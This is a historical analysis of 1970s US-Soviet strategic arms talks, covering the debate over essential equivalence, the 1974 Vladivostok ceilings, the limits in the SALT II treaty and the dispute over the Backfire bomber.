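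By that measure the United States was ahead again. The average American ICBM warhead in Smith's study had a yield of about 1.6 megatons, and the average Soviet one about five. With the accuracies Time reported, a quarter of a mile for American warheads and half a mile for Soviet ones, the American warhead scores about 22 and the Soviet one about 12. This rough calculation fits the FAS Public Interest Report's claim that American missiles could destroy more of the Soviet land-based force than Soviet missiles could destroy of the American one. It also explains why Schlesinger watched Soviet accuracy so closely. If Soviet engineers had halved their miss distance without changing the yield, the Soviet score would have risen to about 47.

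### What would survive an attack

All these are static measures, which compare weapons as they stand in peacetime. Brown (1979), in *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980*, accepted that they were necessary but warned that they could be "extraordinarily misleading". They leave out geography and what each country wants its forces to do. They also encourage officials to copy the other side. For example, the Soviet Union had built a huge air defence system, which Brown thought would be quite unsuitable for the United States.

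Nitze preferred dynamic measures, which come from working through a hypothetical war. An analyst starts with all of a country's weapons, then subtracts those that are not ready to fire, those that an enemy's first strike would destroy, and those that would malfunction or fail to get through defences. The analyst can then compare what remains with the targets. Nitze used this reasoning against people who said that the United States already had far more warheads than it needed. He wrote that they were counting weapons in the inventory, when they should have been counting those that were on alert, reliable, able to survive and under proper control.

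The same method could support the other side of the argument. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, debated Nitze before a congressional budget committee in March 1975. Stone said that thirty American missile submarines were on patrol at all times, that each could fire 150 warheads, and that nobody understood how the Soviets could destroy even a few of the submarines. On his figures, 4,500 warheads would survive even if a Soviet attack destroyed every ICBM, every bomber and every submarine in port. The FAS Public Interest Report put missile reliability at 80 to 90 percent, which would leave at least 3,600 warheads to use against the Soviet Union, which had about fifty large cities. Nitze replied that submarines close to the Soviet Union were already at some risk, and that the United States had to plan for dangers that nobody could yet define.

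The comparison looked much worse for the United States when it covered only land-based missiles. Schlesinger estimated that about 300 of the new Soviet SS-18s could seriously threaten American ICBMs in their silos. The Soviets had tested the missile with five MIRVs, so 300 would carry 1,500 warheads, against 1,054 American silos. He said that he was considering those missiles in isolation. A year later his department acknowledged that fewer than a quarter of American warheads were on land, so even a perfect attack on the silos would not disarm the United States.

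Stone and Schlesinger reached different conclusions largely because they wanted the surviving weapons to do different things. Stone thought it was enough if they could threaten cities and other unprotected targets, while Schlesinger also wanted weapons that could destroy silos. A dynamic calculation is closer to military reality than a count of launchers, but someone must still decide which war to model and what would count as an adequate response.

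Such calculations also do little to make the two sides look equal. They depend on secret figures for reliability and accuracy, and on assumptions about warning and targets that a foreign government has no reason to accept. But a newspaper reader in Bonn or Tokyo could understand that one country had 1,054 ICBMs and the other about 1,600. It therefore took dynamic measures to assess whether the forces were equal and static ones to assess whether they looked equal. Schlesinger accordingly wrote that without a satisfactory new treaty, the Pentagon would have to use static measures in planning its own forces.

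Even real equality would not necessarily have made war less likely. Nitze argued that removing any incentive to strike first in a crisis was more important. He imagined both countries scrapping their ICBMs and building thousands of new ones, each with a throw-weight of no more than 200 pounds. A missile that small could not destroy more than one silo, and some would always fail, so an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. Elliot Richardson, Schlesinger's predecessor as Secretary of Defense, had told Nitze that he put equivalence first. Richardson feared that the American public would not tolerate inferiority for long, and that the most dangerous time would come when the United States set out to regain equality.

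### Was the standard too vague?

Scientists at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought essential equivalence would let the Defense Department justify almost any weapon. With so many measures available, the department could always find one on which the United States was behind, call the gap dangerous and ignore the measures on which it was ahead. The FAS Public Interest Report called this an "open-ended invitation" to a double standard. The United States had never matched the Soviet 50-megaton bomb or 25-megaton missile, and the Soviet Union had never matched the American bomber force. The scientists argued that neither country had lost standing as a result. They found it absurd that Italy or Nepal would lose confidence in the United States over yield-to-weight ratios, which hardly anyone abroad would notice.

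The objection holds for the 1975 wording, which listed technical details and then appealed to the perceptions of countries that could not observe them. It is weaker against the definitions of 1974 and 1980, because a force could fail to meet them. The two countries' forces would have failed Schlesinger's standard if every visible difference had favoured one country, and Brown's if the Soviet Union had acquired a major capability that the United States lacked altogether. Between those extremes, however, an official could not use either definition to work out how many bombers made up for a heavy missile.

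Schlesinger had tried to answer such critics in advance. He argued that if large differences between the forces were harmless, his own plans could not upset the balance either, and that if differences did matter, the critics ought to say what they would do about the Soviet programmes. The scientists avoided this dilemma because they thought that a Soviet lead in silo-killing missiles would not weaken American deterrence, but that matching it would be dangerous. Both countries would then be tempted to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before the silos were hit.

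The vagueness was useful in one respect, because it let the American and Soviet governments keep the forces they had and still call them equal. One side's lead on one measure could offset the other side's lead on another. Equality on every measure would have required one or both countries to rebuild their arsenals. A more exact standard would have forced them to agree on the value of a bomber or a submarine at sea before they could agree on anything else.

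A treaty, however, had to limit something that inspectors or satellites could count. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, Schlesinger held that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not be enough, and that essential equivalence required roughly equal throw-weight. Kissinger and his staff paid more attention to what Moscow might accept and preferred to count launchers, MIRVed ICBMs and warheads.

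## How did equal ceilings win over traded advantages in 1974?

From late 1972, American officials considered two ways to write the next agreement. They could set the same ceiling on launchers for both countries, or let the Soviet Union keep more launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger preferred the trade, known as "offsetting asymmetries", and the Pentagon wanted equal totals. President Ford leaned towards the trade when he first heard the arguments in October 1974, but seven weeks later he and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings.

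### Equal at what level?

The Verification Panel, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired, worked out the first options in late 1972. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, its members agreed that ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers should all count towards one equal total. They considered three levels:

- 2,200 launchers, roughly the American total. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap some of its missiles, and Kissinger doubted that it would do so.
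- 2,500 launchers, roughly the Soviet total. Moscow would have accepted this most easily, but Kissinger was unsure whether Congress would pay for the 300 launchers the United States would need to catch up.
- About 1,500 launchers. Kissinger thought cuts this deep would improve the strategic balance, but the panel had not studied them enough to propose them.

Nixon was even more doubtful about the Soviet level. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 8 March 1973, Kissinger said that a ceiling of 2,500 would give the United States a right to build up, though he could not say whether that right was real or theoretical. "It sure is theoretical," Nixon replied. Two senators who usually supported the military had told him to expect trouble over defence spending. The American force was also due to shrink, because the new bombers and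 submarines cost too much to replace the old ones one for one.

Kissinger told the same meeting that everyone wanted equality but nobody had defined it. It could mean equality in the ability to strike first, the ability to strike back, the numbers of launchers and warheads, or the certainty of destroying the other country. The United States could insist on equal launchers and throw-weight, or it could accept a Soviet lead in both in exchange for an American lead in MIRVs. He already saw the problem with unequal totals, and said that other countries would assume from a serious gap in launchers that the United States was inferior.

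Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of Defense, had a different worry about the trade, which he called "asymmetrical parity." He said that the two countries could not move from it to a more equal outcome later and that each would keep its own advantages.

### The price of a lead in MIRVs

To trade advantages, the two governments had to agree on how many launchers an American lead in MIRVs was worth. They never did.

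The Pentagon opposed any trade. In May 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Kissinger that equal totals, even at 2,500, mattered much more than an agreement that gave the Soviets more launchers. Kissinger complained to Nixon that the Chiefs were "digging in on almost everything". That spring Kissinger preferred to ban MIRVs on all land-based missiles and let the Soviet Union keep its lead in launchers as compensation. That plan became much harder to achieve in August, when the Soviets successfully tested their first MIRV.

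In March 1974 Kissinger went to Moscow and proposed equal throw-weight for land-based missiles with MIRVs, with no limit on those carried by submarines. Brezhnev objected that the Americans wanted to restrict the technology the Soviets were good at and leave their own alone. But he seemed to accept the principle of a trade. Kissinger recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Brezhnev offered to extend the Interim Agreement, which let the Soviets have more launchers, and to allow the United States 1,100 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,000.

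Kissinger thought a lead of 100 was too small and asked for a much wider one. Brezhnev said that if he agreed, it would be their last meeting, "because I will be destroyed". At the summit that summer, Nixon proposed 1,100 to 700, and the Soviets refused.

Brezhnev and Nixon were far apart. With the Soviet lead of 648 missile launchers unchanged, Brezhnev's offer would have given Moscow about 6.5 extra launchers for each extra American missile with MIRVs, while Nixon's would have given it 1.6.

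The American lead was also losing value. At a National Security Council meeting in September 1974, CIA director William Colby told Ford that the Soviets could have about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Colby expected the Soviet Union to pass the planned American force in missile warheads by then without adding any missiles. The United States would stay ahead in total weapons only because of those carried by its bombers.

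At breakfast on 30 August, Kissinger asked Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, whether the delegation could offer Moscow an edge in launchers in exchange for an edge in MIRVs. "MIRV's are a lot of crap," Schlesinger replied. He thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles could not destroy Soviet silos.

### The options of 7 October 1974

Ford had been president for two months when the National Security Council met to discuss what to offer Moscow. Kissinger began with each country's planned forces. The United States expected to have about 2,000 launchers in the 1980s: 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 740 submarine missiles and 240 new B-1 bombers. The Soviet Union would probably have about 2,500, made up of 1,400 ICBMs, 950 submarine missiles and 150 bombers.

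The simplest proposal was a ceiling of 2,000 launchers for each country, which could choose its own mix. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 7 October, Kissinger said the United States could comply by giving up old bombers and Polaris submarine missiles that it already planned to retire. The Soviets would have to cut about 500 launchers they planned to keep, and they would demand compensation for the American forward-based systems.

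Kissinger's main objection was that this proposal left MIRVs unlimited. The United States had been asking for limits on them for a year and a half. If it suddenly stopped, he thought, Soviet leaders would conclude that it planned to put MIRVs on every missile, and they would do the same. He said he would have a hard time defending, even to himself, an agreement with 2,500 launchers and no limits on MIRVs.

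The council also considered adding a limit of 6 million pounds on the throw-weight of each country's missiles. The United States had about 4.5 million pounds, so the limit would have had almost no effect on it. The Soviet Union was about to deploy two new missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19, with a throw-weight of about 7,000 pounds each, and a third, the SS-18, with about 14,000. If the Soviets used their whole allowance on the two smaller types, they could have:

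6,000,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 857 missiles

Kissinger rounded this to 850. To reach even that number, the Soviets would have had to give up every SS-18 and every submarine missile. He thought they would more likely choose about 400 of the new missiles, which would use 2.8 million pounds and leave 3.2 million for older ICBMs and submarine missiles. The CIA had identified 610 silos as candidates for the SS-17 and SS-19 and about 300 for the SS-18. Filling them all would have taken nearly 8.5 million pounds, not counting submarine missiles or older ICBMs.

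The limit was therefore equal on paper, but only the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild its force. Schlesinger liked this because a Soviet force of smaller missiles would have been less able to destroy American silos. Kissinger thought the limit would require a major Soviet decision, and Ford learned at the next meeting that the Soviets would probably reject it outright.

Under Kissinger's alternative, the Soviet Union would have 2,200 launchers and the United States 2,000. In return, the United States could put MIRVs on 1,350 missiles and the Soviet Union on 1,050. The agreement might also ban MIRVs on the heaviest missiles.

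Fred Iklé, who had succeeded Smith as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to offer the same trade on equal terms. Each government could choose either the larger number of launchers or the larger number of MIRVed missiles. He called this "equal rights unequally exercised". Kissinger assumed that the Soviets would choose launchers and the Americans MIRVs, which would produce the same forces as his own proposal without writing the inequality into the text.

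| Option, 7 October | US launchers | Soviet launchers | MIRVed missiles (US / Soviet) | Effect on Soviet plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 2,000 | 2,000 | No limit | About 500 fewer launchers |
| Equal totals and throw-weight | 2,000 | 2,000 | No direct limit | A force rebuilt around smaller missiles |
| Offsetting asymmetries | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,350 / 1,050 | About 300 fewer launchers |
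| Iklé's equal rights | 2,000 or 2,200 | 2,000 or 2,200 | More for whichever country takes fewer launchers | Probably as above |

All four options would have let the United States carry out its existing plans, unless it chose the larger number of launchers under Iklé's option. The disagreement in Washington was mostly about how each option would look and whether Moscow would accept it.

### Schlesinger's case and Ford's doubts

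Schlesinger told Ford, correctly, that unequal totals would have little support in Congress. He also said they would "violate the Jackson Amendment which requires equal numbers", though the amendment only requested equal numbers. He also thought the reasons the United States had accepted fewer launchers in 1972 were getting weaker, because it now had programmes that could bring it up to the Soviet total.

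He also argued against the Soviet demand for compensation. If the negotiators counted the weapons in and around Europe, they would also have to count some 600 Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, 400 cruise missiles and many medium bombers. He thought the two alliances were about equal in such weapons, so neither country was owed extra launchers. Kissinger pointed out that the American aircraft could reach the Soviet Union, while the Soviet weapons mostly could not reach the United States.

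Ford cared more about whether the United States would ever use the rights Schlesinger wanted. He asked what point there was "in having rights" if the programme was not in place or Congress would not fund it. Congress had just cut $4.7 billion from the defence budget, and Ford cited polls in which 54 percent of Americans wanted to spend less on defence. Schlesinger replied that the treaty would run for 11 years and should not bind a future government to smaller numbers. He added that the United States could reach 2,600 launchers cheaply, for about a billion dollars a year, by keeping its old bombers and Polaris missiles alongside the new ones.

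Schlesinger's reply was reasonable as an argument about the 1980s, since nobody knew what Congress would want by then. But he also conceded that the extra launchers would be old weapons the Pentagon would otherwise have retired, so their main purpose would be to make the totals match.

The argument then turned to whether an American lead in missiles with MIRVs was worth a Soviet lead in launchers. Schlesinger said that once a country had 600 or 700 missiles with MIRVs, another 300 were "not that strategically important". He would not give up the "visually very important" equality in launchers to get them. General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that the extra missiles would add little, and admitted that the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Kissinger answered that in that case 200 extra Soviet launchers would not do much harm either.

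Kissinger had the stronger military argument. Even with only three warheads each, 300 missiles would carry 900 warheads, while the extra Soviet launchers would carry 200 if each had one. Schlesinger replied that the extra launchers also meant more Soviet targets for American weapons to hit, but he put more weight on perceptions, saying that the average member of Congress would see an unequal treaty.

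Ford disagreed with Schlesinger. He said he would gladly debate him on the floor of Congress if he had a lead of 300 MIRVed missiles to point to, and he thought Americans would understand weapons on targets better than "a lot of talk about holes and numbers of bombers". The meeting ended without a decision.

### Why equal rights did not solve the problem

Before the council met again on 18 October, Kissinger sent Ford a paper on the options. Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, called equal totals alone "nominal parity" and warned that they could lead to a massive race in MIRVs. He put the chance that Moscow would accept equal throw-weight at "close to zero". The trade now allowed the United States 1,300 missiles with MIRVs. It might look unequal, but he argued that the inequality would have no strategic significance, because the extra 200 Soviet missiles would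 be old and have single warheads. He saw no reason to refuse an agreement that gave the United States a smaller and better force, since it would choose such a force even without one.

Kissinger thought Iklé's version might end some of the "squabbling" about perceptions. Schlesinger's comments at the meeting showed why it might not. If the treaty gave each country a choice, he said, he would advise Ford to take the 2,200 launchers and forgo the extra MIRVs. Both countries would then have the same total, but the United States would have to slow its MIRV programme. Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation in Geneva, said the Soviets would always choose the higher total because they wanted to be seen to have it. Schlesinger said this was why the United States wanted equal totals.

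He and General David Jones, standing in for General Brown, also had evidence from allies. Japan's defence minister had recently asked Schlesinger why the United States had accepted an unequal agreement in 1972. Jones said that European governments counted tanks and ignored their quality, and would probably treat missiles the same way. He added that in negotiations the United States could start with equal totals and later accept unequal ones, but could hardly do the reverse.

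The trade was also harder to verify. Colby said that with detailed rules about changes to silos, American intelligence could count Soviet missiles with MIRVs to within about 100. Without those rules, it could not count them reliably. Kissinger's revised figures gave the United States an advantage of 250 missiles, and Schlesinger said that some of it might disappear in the "verification noise". In March, Brezhnev had offered an advantage of 100, which was no larger than the margin of error. Equal totals without a MIRV limit would have avoided this problem.

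Schlesinger finished with a chart and told Ford that SALT could aim at "arms balance", which meant equal totals, or at "arms stability", which required limits on throw-weight, explosive yield and numbers. Balance, he said, was easier to understand and quicker to negotiate. Stability mattered more for the safety of American missiles, but persuading the Soviets to accept it would take years. If Ford wanted an agreement in 1975, he would have to put balance first.

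Schlesinger had insisted that launchers were a poor measure of strength, and he still wanted to limit throw-weight. But he now made a large concession by accepting that equal launcher totals might come without a throw-weight limit. He called equal totals politically and diplomatically crucial, and said that the country could live with some increase in instability.

### From Moscow to Vladivostok

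Kissinger flew to Moscow later in October. Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, and justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger wrote to Ford that he saw no military problem with this, since the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers and an extra 200 would give the Soviets no meaningful advantage. He still recommended pressing for equal numbers because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer" without them.

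That letter, in the U.S. Department of Defense's history, is strong evidence that domestic politics decided the matter. Kissinger had concluded that conceding 200 launchers would do Ford too much political harm, though his view of their value had not changed.

Even then, both sides' proposals kept part of the trade. Brezhnev was willing to let the United States have 2,400 launchers in 1985, though he expected it not to use the right. The American counterproposal combined traded advantages with equal ceilings. Until the end of 1983, the United States would stay at 2,200 launchers and the Soviet Union at 1,120 missiles with MIRVs. In 1984 and 1985, both countries could have 2,400 launchers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The traded advantages would last for most of the agreement, but Ford could still say that the final ceilings were equal.

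Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 November. According to the Ford Library's record of their opening conversation, *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), Brezhnev said the earlier talks had not really limited arms and had been spurring on the arms race. Ford told him that he would run for president in 1976 and feared that someone else might undercut their policy, and Kissinger joked that the Soviets were working for Jackson.

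That evening, according to Kissinger's later account to the council, Brezhnev again demanded that the agreement count the British and French submarines. He had two generals behind him who produced a piece of paper every time he moved, until he solved the problem by continuing with fewer people in the room. By the end of the next day he had dropped the demand, and the two leaders had also dropped the unequal interim limits. The terms, which were to apply from October 1977 to the end of 1985, were:

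- Each country could have 2,400 launchers, in any mix of ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers.
- Each could put MIRVs on 1,320 of its missiles.
- Neither could build new ICBM silos, though both could enlarge existing ones slightly and replace the missiles in them.
- Missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on heavy bombers would each count as a launcher. The two governments later disagreed about whether this included cruise missiles.

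The Soviet Union gave up more of what it had asked for. It got no extra launchers to compensate for the forward-based systems, the British and French forces, China or its poor access to the sea. It would also have to cut 200 launchers from its projected force of about 2,600, and any mobile missiles it deployed would count toward the ceiling.

The United States gave up the lead in MIRVed missiles that Kissinger had sought since the spring, and got no limit on throw-weight. Ford also agreed to count long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November records that he first offered to count those with a range above 700 kilometres, then called counting them a serious limit on America's ability to use them.

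The Americans had also proposed limiting each country to 200 heavy missiles with MIRVs. Soviet officials said they planned no more than that, but their generals refused to give up the right to more. Kissinger thought this was stupid and remarked that generals must be the same the world over. In October, Schlesinger had made much the same case for unused American launchers.

### The first reactions

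The National Security Council met on 2 December to discuss how to defend the agreement. In the minutes (Ford Library, *National Security Council Meeting*, 1974), Ford said the main achievement was having gone "from non-equivalence to equivalence". Schlesinger told him, "This is an equal agreement," and said that he had the high ground. Schlesinger regretted the lack of a limit on throw-weight, but said the United States was free to build larger missiles and the agreement would not let the Soviets outclass it.

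Ford said the first press reaction had been good but was getting worse. That morning's Wall Street Journal had an editorial headed "Whose Triumph?". Schlesinger considered most of it nonsense and said that Jackson's camp was feeding the criticism. He also expected Jackson's subcommittee to question him. So Jackson was not going to make the agreement's passage easy, even though it included the equal numbers his amendment had asked for.

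Some critics thought the ceilings were too high. Kissinger complained about people who said the negotiators had left "a machine gun in everyone's hands". He told the council that it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, because both countries could destroy each other many times over at either level. Schlesinger asked him not to say so in public while the Pentagon was trying to get its budget through Congress.

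The equal ceiling had already become an argument for spending more. In October Ford had asked what use there was in rights that Congress would not fund. Now he said that they would have to fight to keep American forces up to the agreed level, and Kissinger said that if Congress refused the money, it would be "buying perceived inferiority".

### Why equality won

Equal totals won in Washington mainly because they were easy to state and defend. Ford could explain Vladivostok by pointing to two limits that were the same for both sides. He would have had to explain the trade by telling the Senate why 300 missiles with MIRVs were worth more than 200 silos, while his own Secretary of Defense said they were not.

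Since March the two governments had been unable to agree on how large an American lead in MIRVs should make up for the Soviet lead in launchers. Identical limits also made that agreement unnecessary, because the text no longer gave either side a lead.

The agreement also required little change to American plans, so the Pentagon could support equality without giving up a weapon it wanted. The planned force of 1,976 launchers was 424 below the ceiling. The 550 MIRVed Minuteman missiles and 736 submarine missiles in those plans came to 1,286, just under the limit of 1,320. But the trade would have required little change too, so this does not explain why equal ceilings won.

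Moscow's reasons are less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from Kissinger. He thought Brezhnev wanted to start well with a president who might be in office for six years, and feared an arms race with the United States. Kissinger had told Brezhnev in Moscow that American forces would grow without an agreement. The MIRV limit was also generous to the Soviets. The Americans estimated that the Soviets could have 1,800 MIRVed missiles by 1985 without an agreement, but the firm evidence in October pointed to only 610, and Brezhnev had been willing to stop at 1,000 for the shorter agreement he proposed in March.

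Iklé had warned in October that an agreement should not simply ratify the two countries' programmes, because that would reward the Soviet military. The Vladivostok agreement came close to ratifying them, apart from the 200 Soviet launchers. Kissinger told the council that the two leaders could not have agreed on any lower level. He said the United States would have needed a big programme of its own to get a lower limit on MIRVs, and he did not expect Congress to pay for one.

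## Which inequalities remained under the equal ceilings?

The SALT II treaty of June 1979 kept the equal ceilings that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok and added lower ones within them. The equal numbers did not show how different the two forces still were. One country's launcher could carry far more than the other's, some weapons that could reach the other country did not count toward the ceilings, and a ceiling could force one country to make cuts while the other was already below it.

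### Ceilings within ceilings

The text of the treaty, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, contains four main limits, identical for both countries:

- 2,400 launchers of all kinds when the treaty took effect, falling to 2,250 during 1981.
- Within that total, 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead, and "long-range" meant more than 600 kilometres.
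- Within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles.
- Within the 1,200, no more than 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

A country could, for example, have 820 MIRVed ICBMs, 380 MIRVed submarine missiles, 120 bombers with cruise missiles and 930 other launchers, for a total of 2,250.

Within these limits each government could choose its own combination of weapons, which was called freedom to mix. A government with only 550 MIRVed ICBMs, for example, could have 650 MIRVed submarine missiles. Neither government could dig new ICBM silos, so each could move its force from land to sea but not easily back. The United States, with 1,054 silos, could not have matched the Soviet Union's 1,398 even by scrapping submarines to make room. It could have added mobile ICBMs, but only after a temporary ban on them expired at the end of 1981.

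A few promises applied to only one country. The United States agreed to put no more than three warheads on the Minuteman III, although it had tested the missile with seven. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a light ICBM with a single warhead.

### What each country had to scrap

On the day of the signing each government declared what it had. The table adds the totals and sets them against the ceilings.

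| 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | No new silos |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | None |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | None |
| All launchers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 | 820 |
| MIRVed submarine missiles | 496 | 144 | None |
| All MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 | 752 | 1,320 |

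To get down to 2,250 launchers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254, a tenth of its total, and the United States 33. The Americans could have taken all 33 from the B-52s in storage in Arizona. In *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, General David Jones (1979), by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the weapons the Soviets would give up as old and less capable, but still a significant part of their force. He called the specific limits on the United States "quite nominal".

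Both countries could still add MIRVed missiles, 154 for the United States and 448 for the Soviet Union. The first limit the Soviet Union would have reached was the one of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The two governments had agreed that it had 576 in November 1978, and seven and a half months later it had 608. At that pace it would have reached 820 in the second half of 1983, more than two years before the treaty expired. The American number stayed at 550 throughout.

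None of these cuts became binding, because the treaty did not enter into force. As written, though, the launcher limits were considerably harder on the Soviet Union than on the United States, which is easy to forget when reading the treaty's American critics.

### One launcher is not like another

Those critics focused mostly on the size of the missiles. The Soviet Union had about 300 modern heavy ICBMs, chiefly the SS-18, and the United States had none. The treaty defined a heavy ICBM as one larger than the largest light ICBM that either country had deployed, which was the Soviet SS-19. Like the 1972 agreement, it barred both countries from converting launchers of light missiles into launchers of heavy ones. It also barred new silos, so the United States could not deploy any heavy ICBMs while the Soviet Union kept its 300.

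Daniel Christman, an Army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff, defended the treaty in *The Selling of SALT*. He called the SS-18 the only case where the treaty, as distinct from its temporary protocol, denied the United States the right to match a Soviet system. He put the Minuteman's payload at roughly an eighth of the SS-18's. By that ratio, 300 SS-18s could carry the same payload as about 2,400 Minuteman missiles, and the United States had 1,000. Edward Rowny, a former SALT delegate, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviets led in throw-weight by about three and a half to one.

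One of Christman's two answers was that the Soviets no longer needed large warheads to make up for poor accuracy, because their guidance had become good enough to threaten silos with smaller ones. This is true but not very comforting, since the heavy missiles added little danger only because the lighter ones were already dangerous.

His better answer was that the treaty limited how many warheads each missile could carry. By some estimates, the SS-18 was large enough to carry 40, but the treaty held it to ten, the most the Soviets had tested. It also let each country build one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads. General Jones would have preferred a large cut in the heavy missiles, but he too valued the limit of ten.

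The effect of the limits is easy to work out. The Soviets had tested the SS-19 with six warheads. If they had put ten on each of 300 SS-18s and six on each of 520 SS-19s, they would have used their whole allowance of MIRVed ICBMs and had:

300 × 10 + 520 × 6 = 6,120 warheads

Without the lower limits of 820 and 1,200, the Soviet Union could have made all 1,320 of its MIRVed launchers ICBMs, and the same calculation would have given 9,120 warheads. These figures are close to the forecast Harold Brown gave senators in July 1979. Kaiser (1979), in *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*, reported that Brown expected the Soviet Union to have about 6,000 warheads able to destroy American silos by 1985 with the treaty, and 10,000 without it.

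The 550 American MIRVed ICBMs carried 1,650 warheads. Rowny put the overall Soviet lead in ICBM warheads at three to one, but he acknowledged that a main reason was the small number of warheads the United States put on its missiles. The legal maximum was the same for both countries, and either would have had 8,200 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs if it had filled its allowance with a new ten-warhead missile. The inequality was in what the two countries had built and were likely to build by 1985.

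The United States still had more warheads in total, with 9,200 to the Soviet Union's 5,000 at the start of 1979. SALT II did not limit the total. Brown thought the Soviets might reach 13,000 to 18,000 by 1985 without the treaty and 9,500 with it. Even the lower figure was nearly double their 1979 total and higher than the American total for that year.

Counting warheads would also have concealed some inequalities. Schlesinger said "Poseidon is not a very good weapon" because it could not destroy a silo, according to the OSD Historical Office's history of the Pentagon. A Poseidon tube and an SS-18 silo each counted as one MIRVed launcher.

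Counting launchers also understated American strength in bombers. A B-52 counted as one launcher, but the treaty let it carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles. The United States had nearly four times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union and was further along with cruise missiles. The United States could have equipped 274 bombers with them without giving up any MIRVed missiles, though it was never likely to do so. At 20 each, those bombers would have carried 5,480 cruise missiles, which is more warheads than the entire Soviet strategic force had at the beginning of 1979.

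### Aircraft in Europe and allied forces

The treaty left out the F-111 bombers that the United States kept in Britain, the aircraft on its carriers in the Mediterranean, and the nuclear forces of Britain and France, all of which Moscow had long wanted to count. It also left out about 75 FB-111s, a version of the F-111 that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept in the United States.

All of these exclusions favoured the United States. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, listed the omission of forward-based systems and allied forces among the American advantages of the 1974 agreement. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, considered both disputes "resolved" by the equal ceilings. They were resolved in that Moscow had stopped asking for extra launchers as compensation, but the aircraft and submarines remained.

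Soviet weapons aimed at Europe, including the new SS-20 missile, did not count either. Senator John Warner of Virginia pointed to another gap when he asked Brown about 75 old Soviet submarines, whose some 300 short-range cruise missiles might attack American coastal cities. Brown replied that they could in theory, but that the Soviets meant them for use against ships.

### The Backfire bomber

The longest argument about what to leave out of the ceilings concerned a Soviet bomber, the Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. Stephen Croker, an American Air Force colonel, followed the dispute from Vladivostok to Vienna in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980). He found that officials in Washington agreed about much of the evidence. The Soviets had divided the aircraft about equally between their long-range air force and their navy, for use against Europe and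 ships. The bomber also had a marginal ability to reach the United States, since without refuelling it could fly high over the country on a one-way mission and land in a third country.

The CIA's estimate of the Backfire's range was well below the Defense Intelligence Agency's, and there was also disagreement about whether an aircraft's range or its purpose should decide if it counted as a heavy bomber. A Defense Department task force considered the Backfire either the best medium bomber in the world or the worst heavy one. The treaty listed the existing heavy bombers by name, which avoided the question, and the Backfire was not on the list. By Christman's account, it was superior in some respects to the Myasishchev, or "Bison", a Soviet aircraft that did count.

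The American position on the Backfire changed several times. Just after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 would count toward the ceilings. Back in Washington, he then let the delegation try to include the Backfire, and the American draft of March 1975 listed it as a heavy bomber. In January 1976 he offered Brezhnev a separate limit of 275 Backfires until 1982, tied to terms for American cruise missiles, but could not get an agreement. Brezhnev had given two American administrations his word that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and he treated any further demand as an insult.

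Most of the Carter administration decided that counting the Backfire bomber under the ceiling was not worth a dispute. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw that Moscow would never agree, because it would have to scrap other launchers to stay within the limit. The State Department thought the Backfire no more effective than the more numerous American aircraft in Europe, and feared that the United States would lose more than it gained if negotiators reopened the question of those aircraft. Brown cared more about protecting cruise missiles. The Joint Chiefs continued to recommend counting the Backfire.

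The two governments settled for a Soviet promise outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, in Vienna, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber. In it, the Soviet Union promised not to give the bomber the ability to strike the United States, whether by extending its range or refuelling it in flight, and not to produce it faster than "the present rate".

The statement did not give the rate. Washington had told Moscow beforehand that it would publicly put the figure at 30 a year (Office of the Historian, *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*). When Carter asked for confirmation, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. The argument continued until the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure and remarked that it was another Soviet concession. In August the White House told the Senate that any significant improvement in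 the aircraft's range or payload would break the promise. The Soviets replied that American interpretations did not bind them.

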